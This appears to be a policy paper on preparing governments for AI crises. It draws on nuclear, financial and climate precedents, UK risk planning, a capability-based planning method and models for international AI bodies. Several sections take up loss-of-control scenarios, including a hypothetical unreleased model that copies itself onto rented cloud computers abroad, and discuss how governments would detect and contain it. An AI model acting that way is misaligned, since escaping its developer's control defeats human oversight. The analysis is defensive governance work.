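American officials began to design international control of atomic energy only after the US bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made it urgent. Physicists such as Niels Bohr had pressed for talks with the Soviet Union since 1944, but nobody had worked out an institution to propose by the time of the bombings. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. That month the US secretary of state asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out the American position. Acheson's committee handed the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the ideas. The consultants finished in about two months.

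The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued against relying on inspection, because a uranium mine or an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If countries ran these facilities themselves, inspectors would have to prove what a government intended, and the government would have every reason to obstruct them. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, while countries remained free to do safer work such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no decisive lead and other countries would have time to react.

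The plan was more detailed than a list of functions but much less complete than a treaty. The consultants did not specify how the Authority would vote, what would happen to a violator, or when the United States would give up its own bombs.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch insisted on changing it. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for violations, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In December the UN commission endorsed a report along Baruch's lines by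 ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan probably could not have passed even without Baruch's additions, which Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked. His clause on the veto did give Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the original report would also have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had a monopoly on the bomb.

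President Eisenhower revived the subject in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. The agency promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Governments had in effect adopted the inspection of national facilities that Lilienthal's consultants had thought inadequate, without the international takeover of mines and enrichment plants that was supposed to make it work. The agency's inspections covered little in its first decade and became widespread only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

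### The Chernobyl conventions

The agency proved useful in a way its founders had not planned. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet authorities told other countries nothing for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn other countries.

The IAEA already had guidelines on how countries should warn and help one another in a nuclear accident. It had brought experts together on this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and it published guidelines because governments were not ready to accept binding rules. Those issued in 1984 covered emergency assistance, and a second set in 1985 covered which events a country should report, what information it should pass on, and how neighbouring countries should plan together.

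In May 1986, after the Chernobyl explosion, the leaders of the G7 and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, separately called for an international system for reporting nuclear accidents. Government experts met in Vienna for four weeks in July and August and turned the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing guidelines into two draft treaties. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident took effect a month later, and the convention on assistance followed in February 1987.

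The negotiators turned some of the advice into duties. A country where an accident happens must notify states that the fallout may reach, directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, where and when. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for the size of a release, so the country with the accident makes the first judgement about whether it must notify others. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. On joint planning, the treaty only invites states to consider further arrangements.

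Wilkinson and colleagues credit Chernobyl with spurring agreement on international nuclear safety norms. Rules on running reactors safely took much longer than rules on warning neighbouring countries. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies mainly on national reports that other members review. One explanation is that the International Atomic Energy Agency had drafts on notification and assistance but no comparable draft treaty on reactor safety. Another is that sending a warning costs far less than rebuilding a reactor. The two explanations are hard to separate because officials tend to write the cheaper agreements first.

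For AI, the nearest equivalent would be guidelines on when a government should tell others that a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control. Governments that refuse a treaty on this today might accept guidelines, and the 1986 negotiators turned their guidelines into a treaty in a single summer.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson had been telling his staff to prepare for a financial crisis since he became US Treasury secretary in July 2006. The collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 made the work urgent. Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, two of Paulson's officials, wrote a memo on what to do if something worse followed, and in April Paulson took them to discuss it with Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Kashkari and Swagel called the memo "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan",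 after fire alarms kept behind glass.

The memo contained four options, which Swagel (2009) describes in an account of his time at the Treasury. The government could buy the mortgage-related assets that banks could no longer sell, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance homeowners' risky loans with a federal guarantee. One outside estimate put the losses of American financial institutions on mortgage securities at $250 billion, and the memo outlined a $500 billion fund. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts but was still a list of options, with no draft legislation.

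Paulson did not ask Congress for the money that spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that legislators would give a Treasury secretary such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked on the rescue at the Treasury, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that if Congress had refused, the request might have caused the collapse it was meant to prevent. Swagel believed Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could announce that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and by then it might be too late.

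Congress did grant one set of standby powers that summer. At the end of July it allowed the Treasury to put almost unlimited money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. It also allowed the companies' regulator to take them over. Paulson hoped that having the powers would calm investors, so that he would not have to use them. The government took over both companies less than six weeks later.

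The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, the first of the memo's options. Paulson disliked anything that resembled nationalisation, and he expected the announcement of such a large buyer to raise the assets' price by itself. Swagel adds that, in his judgement, no House Republican would have voted for the government to buy stakes in banks, and the Democrats would not have passed the plan alone.

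The three-page text also barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. This caused an uproar, and Swagel came to think that such a sparse text had been a mistake. The House voted the bill down on 29 September by 228 to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9 per cent that day. Congress passed a longer version on 3 October. Legislators had added a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and limits on executive pay. They also required firms that sold assets to the Treasury to give it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Swagel complains that the warrant requirement made it harder to design a fair auction.

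The act's definition of "troubled assets" turned out to matter more than any of these clauses. It covered mortgages and securities based on them, but also any other financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, thought it necessary to buy for the stability of the markets. It could therefore include bank shares. Jester and colleagues had doubted the plan to buy assets and considered it important that the law give the Treasury broad authority.

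The Treasury needed that authority within days. American share prices fell by 18 per cent in the week after the act passed, and staff concluded that asset purchases would be too slow. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and the Treasury would have had to price each one it bought. The first auctions could not start before December, and Swagel expected them to reach only $5 billion or $10 billion a month. Buying shares would also have a larger effect per dollar, since Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital supports $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets takes one dollar of assets off a bank's books.

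Six months earlier, the memo had mentioned buying shares in banks, but nobody had worked out the terms. Staff had been preparing a scheme to match whatever private investors put in, and by October there were hardly any private investors. Staff wrote new terms in four days, from 9 to 13 October. On the 13th the nine largest banks agreed to sell shares to the Treasury. The shares carried no ordinary voting rights and paid a dividend of 5 per cent, rising to 9 per cent after five years. On 12 November Paulson announced that he would not buy mortgage assets. By late January the share programme had put $194 billion into 317 institutions.

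The interest-rate premium that banks charged one another fell from about 3.5 percentage points to one after the announcement. The share purchases cannot explain the whole fall, because regulators guaranteed bank debt at the same time, and the premium was still twice its level before Lehman's failure. In both insider accounts, officials are also defending their own work. Swagel insists that Paulson really meant to buy assets and changed course as markets worsened after the vote, but Jester and colleagues recall that he told President Bush before the final vote that a capital programme would probably be necessary. If Jester and colleagues are right, Congress approved a plan that the secretary already doubted.

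The memo helped a little by making officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve familiar with the choices and by listing an alternative to the option Paulson preferred. The broad clause made it legal to switch. A similar clause in an AI emergency law would let a minister who had planned to suspend one model restrict computing power instead. Legislators would be right to demand in return the kind of oversight Congress added in 2008.

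### The Kigali Amendment

States adopted the Kigali Amendment without any crisis, so it is a less apt model for crisis preparation than Chatham House suggests.

Manufacturers had switched to hydrofluorocarbons after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted older refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer. The replacements do little harm to ozone but trap a lot of heat. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the protocol to phase them down. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a draft amendment later that year and kept submitting revised versions. India, China and several Gulf states resisted, arguing that greenhouse gases belonged under the UN's climate treaty. They also worried about the cost of substitutes and whether those would work in very hot countries.

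Ordinary diplomacy ended the deadlock. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on the phase-down, and chemical companies had alternatives to sell. By 2015 India had submitted its own draft, and that year the parties agreed to negotiate an amendment in 2016. They adopted it that October in Kigali, Rwanda.

The final text kept the early drafts' basic mechanism of step-by-step cuts in production and consumption under the protocol's existing rules, but the negotiators gave way on the timetable. Rich countries had to start cutting in 2019. China and most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use, and India and a few others until 2028. Countries with extreme heat could claim an exemption for some equipment.

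Chatham House thinks that the existing draft led to a faster agreement. That may be so, but the agreement still took seven years, and its pace depended on India's and China's consent. The same paper describes informal discussions alongside the official negotiations, in which delegates could try out positions without committing their governments. Those discussions may have helped more than the draft did. The case does support one good argument for preparing, which is that a finished text can also be adopted when there is no crisis.

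### What went with adoption

| Plan | Readiness | Waiting time | Fit to the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency currency, 1908 | Dormant power, with notes in stock | Six years | Good for a run on cash, no help against the loss of gold | Used in 1914, after Congress widened access |
| Aldrich plan, 1912 | Draft bill | Almost two years | Good, though the panic had passed | Adopted in 1913 under different control |
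| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | Detailed list of functions | Three months | Good on the technology, poor on Soviet distrust | Refused, and a weaker agency followed in 1957 |
| IAEA accident guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Non-binding text | One to two years | Good | Two treaties within five months |
| "Break the Glass" memo, 2008 | List of options | Five months | Poor for the preferred option, good for another | Fund approved, then spent on bank shares |
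| Kigali Amendment, first drafts 2009 | Draft amendment | Seven years | No crisis | Adopted in 2016 with separate timetables |

The plans that succeeded were not always better prepared than the one that failed. Lilienthal's consultants had thought through their institution far more thoroughly than the Treasury had thought through buying bank shares. The Kigali drafts were complete legal texts, but they took the longest to be adopted.

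The consent of those who could block a plan better explains which plans succeeded. In each successful case, they had come to want some solution, even if they disliked the one on offer. The Democrats of 1913 wanted a banking reform, and Gorbachev wanted a warning system after Chernobyl. Sponsors of the successful plans also gave way on control, oversight or timing, while the working parts stayed much the same. Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy failed because Stalin wanted a bomb and Baruch added demands to a plan that was already hard for Moscow to accept.

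Most of the successful plans also had an existing institution to carry them out. The Treasury, the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol already had staff, members and procedures, and the Financial Stability Board similarly took over from an existing forum in 2009. The Federal Reserve is the exception, and it took almost a year to open after Congress created it.

The six cases in the table cannot establish any of this, and the sample leans towards success. Historians write about plans that became institutions, or that failed as memorably as Baruch's. Plans that nobody consulted leave little evidence, and neither do plans that officials consulted and rejected as useless. Some losing plans are known only because they competed with a winning one, as branch banking did in 1910. Others are known because they were written for the wrong emergency, like the influenza plan Britain had when the coronavirus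 arrived in 2020. To learn how often preparation helps, researchers would have to take a dated list of proposals and track what happened to each one. Friedman's discouraging review of his own proposals was a small exercise of this kind.

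## Deciding which crises and functions to prepare for

The influenza plan Britain had in 2020 came from a reasonable ranking of risks. From 2005 until the coronavirus pandemic, the government's risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza above every other civil emergency. Officials told Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent in any year, since there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a bad one might kill 750,000 people. Hallett (2024), in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, accepts that influenza was and still is the largest predictable threat from disease, but concludes that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic.

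### Two scenarios and the gap between them

The government's method described each group of risks by a single "reasonable worst case", the worst version that officials found plausible. Infectious disease in people had two. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. An outbreak of another new disease, which officials modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, far fewer than in the first scenario and far more than in the second.

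Officials also assumed a particular response in each scenario. They believed they could not stop influenza from spreading, so the 2011 national strategy aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. They assumed basic contact tracing would control the smaller outbreak. Neither scenario involved testing and tracing millions of people, and Britain had no system that could do it. The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

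In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) blame the planners' failure to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hallett lists widespread infection without symptoms in every influenza pandemic since 1918. The planners' larger mistake was using one scenario to represent all pandemics.

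Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible Cabinet Office unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach to the inquiry. Nobody could plan for everything, she said, so the system identified capabilities and relied on adapting them quickly. Her unit lacked the capacity to work through many scenarios. That is a fair point about resources, but officials can adapt only what exists, and the two scenarios gave no department a reason to build a large tracing system. Several departments also argued that nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. Hallett rejected this because two other dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared in the previous twenty years.

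### AI in Britain's risk assessment

An unprecedented AI accident fits badly into a system like this. The influenza estimate came from counting past pandemics, but officials have almost no past cases of a model escaping its developer's control. The 2019 rules also excluded any scenario that officials thought had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. Such scenarios went onto a list for later review, according to an extract from the rules published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above this threshold, so the rule would exclude them only if officials disbelieved the forecasts.

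How AI is classified probably matters more. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over many years. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assess it by a separate method in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). They must also consider how AI makes acute risks worse, so they consider an AI-assisted cyberattack as a cyberattack. An emergency that begins with the AI system itself has no obvious place in this classification.

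At least one government risk register covers AI accidents. In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the national register. He said the science ministry's own AI risk register already included them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

But if a scenario appears only in one ministry's register, the others may not prepare for it. Hallett recommended abolishing the system in which a single department leads preparation for each major emergency, partly because it can stall when no department is responsible for a new kind of crisis. The UK Government (2025) has kept lead departments but given the Cabinet Office a stronger role. Mengesha and colleagues see the best opening for work on AI crises in the National Capabilities Assessment, a 2026 exercise that covered all 23 of the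 UK's response capabilities. They found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do, without assuming which event will require it. American defence planners have used it for decades. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published a list of capabilities derived from fifteen scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues think this emphasis on terrorism skewed the list. Their August 2026 paper, produced through a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, adapts the method to AI and tries to limit such bias by fixing in advance how the scenarios must differ.

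The method begins with four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power through AI, and AI-related biological and cyber crises. For each class, the researchers choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario that fits each combination of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether few or many people have access to the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. For cyber crises, they ask about access, whether somebody intends the outcome, and whether the system acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit a combination, they take the most severe one. Three questions give eight combinations, so four full classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper puts the actual number at 28 in one place and 29 in another.

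A capability pairs a function with a target. For example, the function "contain" and the target "compute" together mean that a government can cut off the computers running a dangerous system. The researchers listed 65 such pairs.

To rate a capability against a scenario, they move through the scenario in order of time. They stop at the first moment when the need has arisen, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They then apply three yes-or-no tests, called gates, and two three-point scales:

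- Applicable (A): does the capability meet a need that the scenario creates? If it does not, the rating ends there.
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?
- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government improvise it in time? If not, someone has to build it beforehand.
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, no visible difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
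- Externalities (X): from 1, a cost in money and effort only, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule scores each capability by the share of scenarios in which A is yes, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2, so a capability scores well if it helps at least partly in many scenarios without doing severe damage. The "decisive-only" rule requires E to be 3. A worst-case rule counts only scenarios that threaten human existence, and only capabilities that are necessary and at least partly effective in them. Ministers can change the rule without repeating the ratings.

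All of these rules can be applied without assigning a probability to any scenario. The researchers concede that leaving out probabilities is not neutral, because if every scenario counts equally, whoever compiles the library effectively sets the weights.

### What the pilot found

The researchers tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and describe the numbers as illustrative. A different team might well have chosen other scenarios and given different ratings.

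Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored highest under most rules. If a larger panel of experts confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept, or while states still disagreed about danger thresholds. On these ratings, however, coordination is useful in many crises but seldom ends one. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions helped in only 4 per cent of scenarios, or about one, while containing an AI system's deployment scored highest, at 32 per cent.

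This result may come partly from the definitions. "Mobilise institutions" is so general that it would probably help at least a little in almost any crisis, and the no-regret rule favours anything that helps a little in many crises. A narrower capability, such as suspending one customer's cloud account, would probably score worse even if a government needed it more.

The ratings also suggest that only one of the 13 capabilities would usually be available without preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyber crises, where existing agencies can do some of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only part of the set may in effect have nothing. A few people's judgements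 are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, but the possibility is a good reason to test a prepared option from the first alert to the final shutdown.

### A model on rented computers

The researchers mention, but do not work through, a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose the developer is in one country, the computers are in another, and the model has done no tangible harm yet.

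The developer has the best chance of detecting this, because its own logs may show the copying. The cloud company sees a paying customer who uses a lot of computing power, and it cannot recognise a model that nobody outside the developer has seen. A safety institute might recognise the model if it had tested it, but searching foreign data centres is not its job. California has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but a developer must first notice the incident, and the report helps only if the official who receives it can act on it.

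It is also unclear who is responsible for responding. At home, it might be the science ministry, the cyber security agency or the police. Internationally, it might be either of two governments. The 1986 nuclear convention requires the country where an accident happens to warn others, but this accident arguably happened in two countries, and no treaty settles which of them must give the warning.

Officials would need the developer to tell them what the model can do, and the cloud company to preserve evidence and then suspend the account. The developer's government may be able to compel the developer, but it has no direct authority over computers abroad. The host government has that authority but may know nothing about the model. Ordinary requests for legal help between countries often take months.

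The capability "contain compute" illustrates how the ratings work. Raters must assume that enabling capabilities, such as a good detection system, are missing, so officials learn of the copy late. Containment is applicable, and probably necessary, since nothing else reliably stops a model that is already running. Its effectiveness is 3 if this is the only copy and perhaps 1 if others are running elsewhere. The externalities are low if the company suspends one account, but much higher if it has to shut down a data centre that hospitals also use. A government could improvise containment with a phone call if the company is willing, but an unwilling company would have to be under an existing legal duty to act. These conditions are more useful than the score because a government could arrange several of them beforehand.

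| Question | What no existing body can reliably answer | Function needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it? | Whether an unknown model on rented computers is the missing one | Receive alerts from developers and cloud companies, and match them |
| How dangerous is it? | What the model can do, if only its developer has tested it | Assess a model at short notice, with access to the developer's records |
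| Who owns the problem? | Which ministry leads at home, and which government leads abroad | Assign a lead in advance and warn other governments |
| Who can stop it? | How to get computers in another country switched off within hours | Order containment at home and act quickly on foreign requests |
| Is it over? | Whether copies remain elsewhere | Verify containment |

One body doesn't have to perform all five functions, and existing international institutions divide similar work in different ways. Stopping the model will probably be the hardest function to arrange, because both countries need the legal powers to do it and an agreement to use them on each other's behalf.

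### Preparing for the wrong crisis

A government could build everything in the table and still have prepared for the wrong event. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* illustrates this danger with the Maginot Line. France, alarmed by Germany in the 1930s, kept building fortifications along the border, but in 1940 German motorised forces went around them through the Ardennes. The first big AI shock could mislead governments in a similar way. For example, a deepfake that causes a stock market panic might lead them to make rules on fake videos. By the time something more dangerous happened, politicians would have taken sides and the laws would already be in place.

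In almost any AI crisis, somebody has to take the first report, find out what happened, decide who leads and reach other governments. Governments can prepare for these functions without predicting the specific crisis. The UK Government reasons in this way when it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. Leicht wants better preparation and less reliance on shocks, but a harsher critic could say that AI crises are too varied to plan for, and that any library of 28 scenarios will miss the one that happens. This critic is probably right about the scenarios, but almost any crisis the library missed would still require the same functions.

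The pilot gives this reply some support for coordination, though there were few ratings and the definition of the capability was generous. It gives less support for containment, since even the highest-scoring capability was decisive in only about a third of scenarios. It would make sense to prepare one coordinating arrangement and several separate containment powers, and to expect most of those powers to go unused in any one crisis.

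Britain's experience before 2020 is a further reason for caution. Hammond defended the influenza-centred system with a version of this reply, because she expected capabilities to carry over from one emergency to another. Mass testing and tracing would have been useful in many kinds of pandemic, but none of the existing scenarios required it, and nobody built it. The same functions may be needed in different crises, but planners still need varied scenarios to identify them.

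The table above has the same weakness, because it comes from a single case in which everyone knew an AI model was involved. Leicht points out that a cyberattack or an epidemic may look ordinary at first, and that investigators may discover AI's role only after political interest has passed. He recommends investing in the ability to trace such harms to AI quickly. That function is missing from the table, and a second scenario, such as a power failure of unknown cause, would have shown the need for it.

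## Choosing among models for an international AI body

A government whose AI model was running on rented computers abroad would need other governments to act, and researchers have proposed dozens of international bodies that could organise their response. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals into seven institutional models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four models of their own. Five of the eleven researchers in the second group worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such a body would have to oversee, though the group is fairly critical of its own ideas.

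Maas and Villalobos conclude that most of the proposals are vague and do not work out the features a body would need to be effective. On the four levels of readiness, these proposals are bare ideas or lists of functions. The precedents are more useful to a drafter because they have charters, voting rules and budgets to copy. The table merges the two sets of models by function.

| Function | Ho and colleagues' version | Main precedent | What the body would do for AI |
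|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Publish an agreed account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is |
| Build political agreement | None | G7, G20 and OECD | Give governments a place to settle principles and start treaty talks |
| Set standards and help countries meet them | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force | Write safety rules and check that national regulators apply them |
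| Enforce limits | The same organization, if states accept monitoring | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect data centres and developers |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Financial Stability Board, World Health Organization alerts | Warn governments and coordinate their response |
| Do joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Study safety, or build advanced AI, on shared computers |
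| Share access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Supply AI to countries that cannot build it |

A large share of the proposals cover enforcement, but few cover emergency response, which a government would need first in a crisis. Ho and colleagues also leave it out of their list of eight functions.

### A scientific panel

Scientists for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) review published research and write long reports on it. The IPCC does no research of its own. Government delegates then go through each report's summary with the scientists line by line, and any change the delegates want must agree with the full report. A government that has approved every line finds it hard to dispute the science afterwards. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

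The IPCC also had a much stronger scientific base to build on than an AI body would have. Scientists had been producing multilateral climate assessments for almost two decades before governments founded it in 1988, and they had plentiful data and a well-understood physical mechanism. In advanced AI, companies hold the important data, experts disagree about whether the technology could cause human extinction, and a model may be obsolete before reviewers finish assessing it.

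Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Kemp and others for a panel that would publish a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues in between. Mulgan and others would add an observatory with a standard database of AI incidents and a registry of the most important systems. The registry might be more useful than the reports for crisis preparation, since it could help officials work out whose model they had found.

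In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, observes that action on climate change remains difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear. An AI panel could likewise do its job perfectly without leading to any change. The scientists who assess the ozone layer have had more effect, probably because they report to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can tighten the treaty's existing limits. An AI panel would also need to report to a body that has the power to act on its findings and a duty to respond to them.

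A panel is quicker to set up than the other models. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report about four months after its first meeting. Four months is far too long in an emergency, but an existing panel can lend a government experts whom other countries have accepted.

### A standards and certification body

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards matter because countries can refuse flights from places that fall short of them. The Financial Action Task Force has a similar effect on banking rules, and Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside it follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

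Robert Trager, who also worked on Ho's paper, and others have proposed an AI version, which Maas and Villalobos summarise. An international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own developers. Certified countries would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and products with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. Developers would reveal their secrets only to their own government, which would remove one of the main objections to foreign inspectors. Governments without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor developers for them.

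The threat of exclusion works in aviation because nearly every country needs other countries' airports. AI is harder to exclude, since customs cannot stop a model that anyone can download. The countries that most need certifying are also the least dependent on the others. According to the UN panel's report, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. A middle-sized country that refused American AI would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States.

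Ho and colleagues suggest other incentives, such as making access to computing power or advanced AI systems conditional on joining. But the United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so this would put pressure on almost every country except the United States, which has the most frontier developers. A certification body could hardly make the United States and China accept a standard, though it could bring other countries up to one that both had accepted.

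Writing standards is also slow, and by the time a committee has agreed on rules for a frontier model, that model may be widely available. Ho and colleagues propose that the organisation work with faster expert groups. Research by von Ingersleben, cited by Maas and Villalobos, found that American and Chinese specialists readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. A standards body could therefore begin with standards for testing models and address acceptable risk later.

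### An inspectorate

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. They compared it to the IAEA, as many others have.

The IAEA's inspections are a form of accounting. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure, seal and film it, then compare what they find with the country's records. If something is missing, they report to the agency's board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council. This works because bomb material is scarce, hard to make and physically measurable. Most countries also got help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspections, and both superpowers wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Even so, the agency took decades to become effective. It adopted its first inspection rules only in 1961,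 and states did not agree on much stronger inspection powers until 1997.

An AI inspectorate would track chips and data centres, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and large data centres are hard to hide. But the trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Monitoring chips also becomes less useful over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $10 million in four years, perhaps in a data centre too small for inspectors to watch.

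Maas and Villalobos report that Drexel and Depp think such close oversight would be prohibitively difficult to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing secrets, which would answer part of this objection. They also note that states agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after difficult negotiations, but never did so for biological weapons. Biological weapons may be the closer parallel to AI, since a stolen microbe can be grown from a single sample and a stolen model can be copied. Howard has a separate worry, that central control over frontier AI would entrench the companies that already lead.

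Stewart suggests imitating a more modest part of the IAEA, its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. A government could invite such a mission without waiting for a treaty. A full inspectorate also needs agreed limits to enforce, and no treaty yet limits the training of frontier AI. An inspectorate is worth including among the options for a crisis that frightens the United States and China equally, with advisory missions as the fallback.

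### An emergency coordination body

When a country is looking for a fugitive, Interpol can send its members a "red notice". The notice is a request, and each member decides under its own law how to respond. According to Maas and Villalobos, Gutierrez has proposed a body that would issue similar alerts about dangerous AI systems. Member states would govern it by supermajority, a technical secretariat would send the alerts, and developers could contest them before an arbitration board.

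In the case of the model on rented computers, the developer's government would give the secretariat whatever might identify the model, such as its file sizes, its network traffic or the account that paid for the machines. The secretariat would pass this to the host government, which would use its own legal powers to suspend the account. The arbitration board matters because a government could misuse an AI alert to damage a foreign competitor, just as governments have misused Interpol's notices to pursue political opponents.

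The existing emergency bodies have few powers of their own and depend on capable members. The Financial Stability Board, for example, brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators that can act in their own countries. Few countries have an authority with comparable power over AI developers. Officials in finance and health also often see the first signs of trouble in their own data, whereas an AI developer may be the only one that knows its model has escaped.

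Maas and Villalobos suspect that international coordination would be far too slow once somebody has deployed a dangerous system. This is a serious objection to a body that must debate each case. An alert service could avoid most of the delay if its members agreed beforehand on what an alert contains, who receives it at night and how soon they must reply. It would still fail against a model that spread within minutes. Without the service, though, governments would have to do the same work through embassies and personal contacts.

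Other proposals would give an emergency body more powers. Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board could also block people from uploading highly dangerous models, a power that many governments would resist. Chesterman earlier proposed an agency that could trace a "rogue" AI to those responsible, a function Leicht wants. Scharre and others propose rules for encounters between autonomous weapons, which would require an agreement but no new body. They base these rules on the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet naval ships should behave when they met at sea.

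### Joint research and shared access

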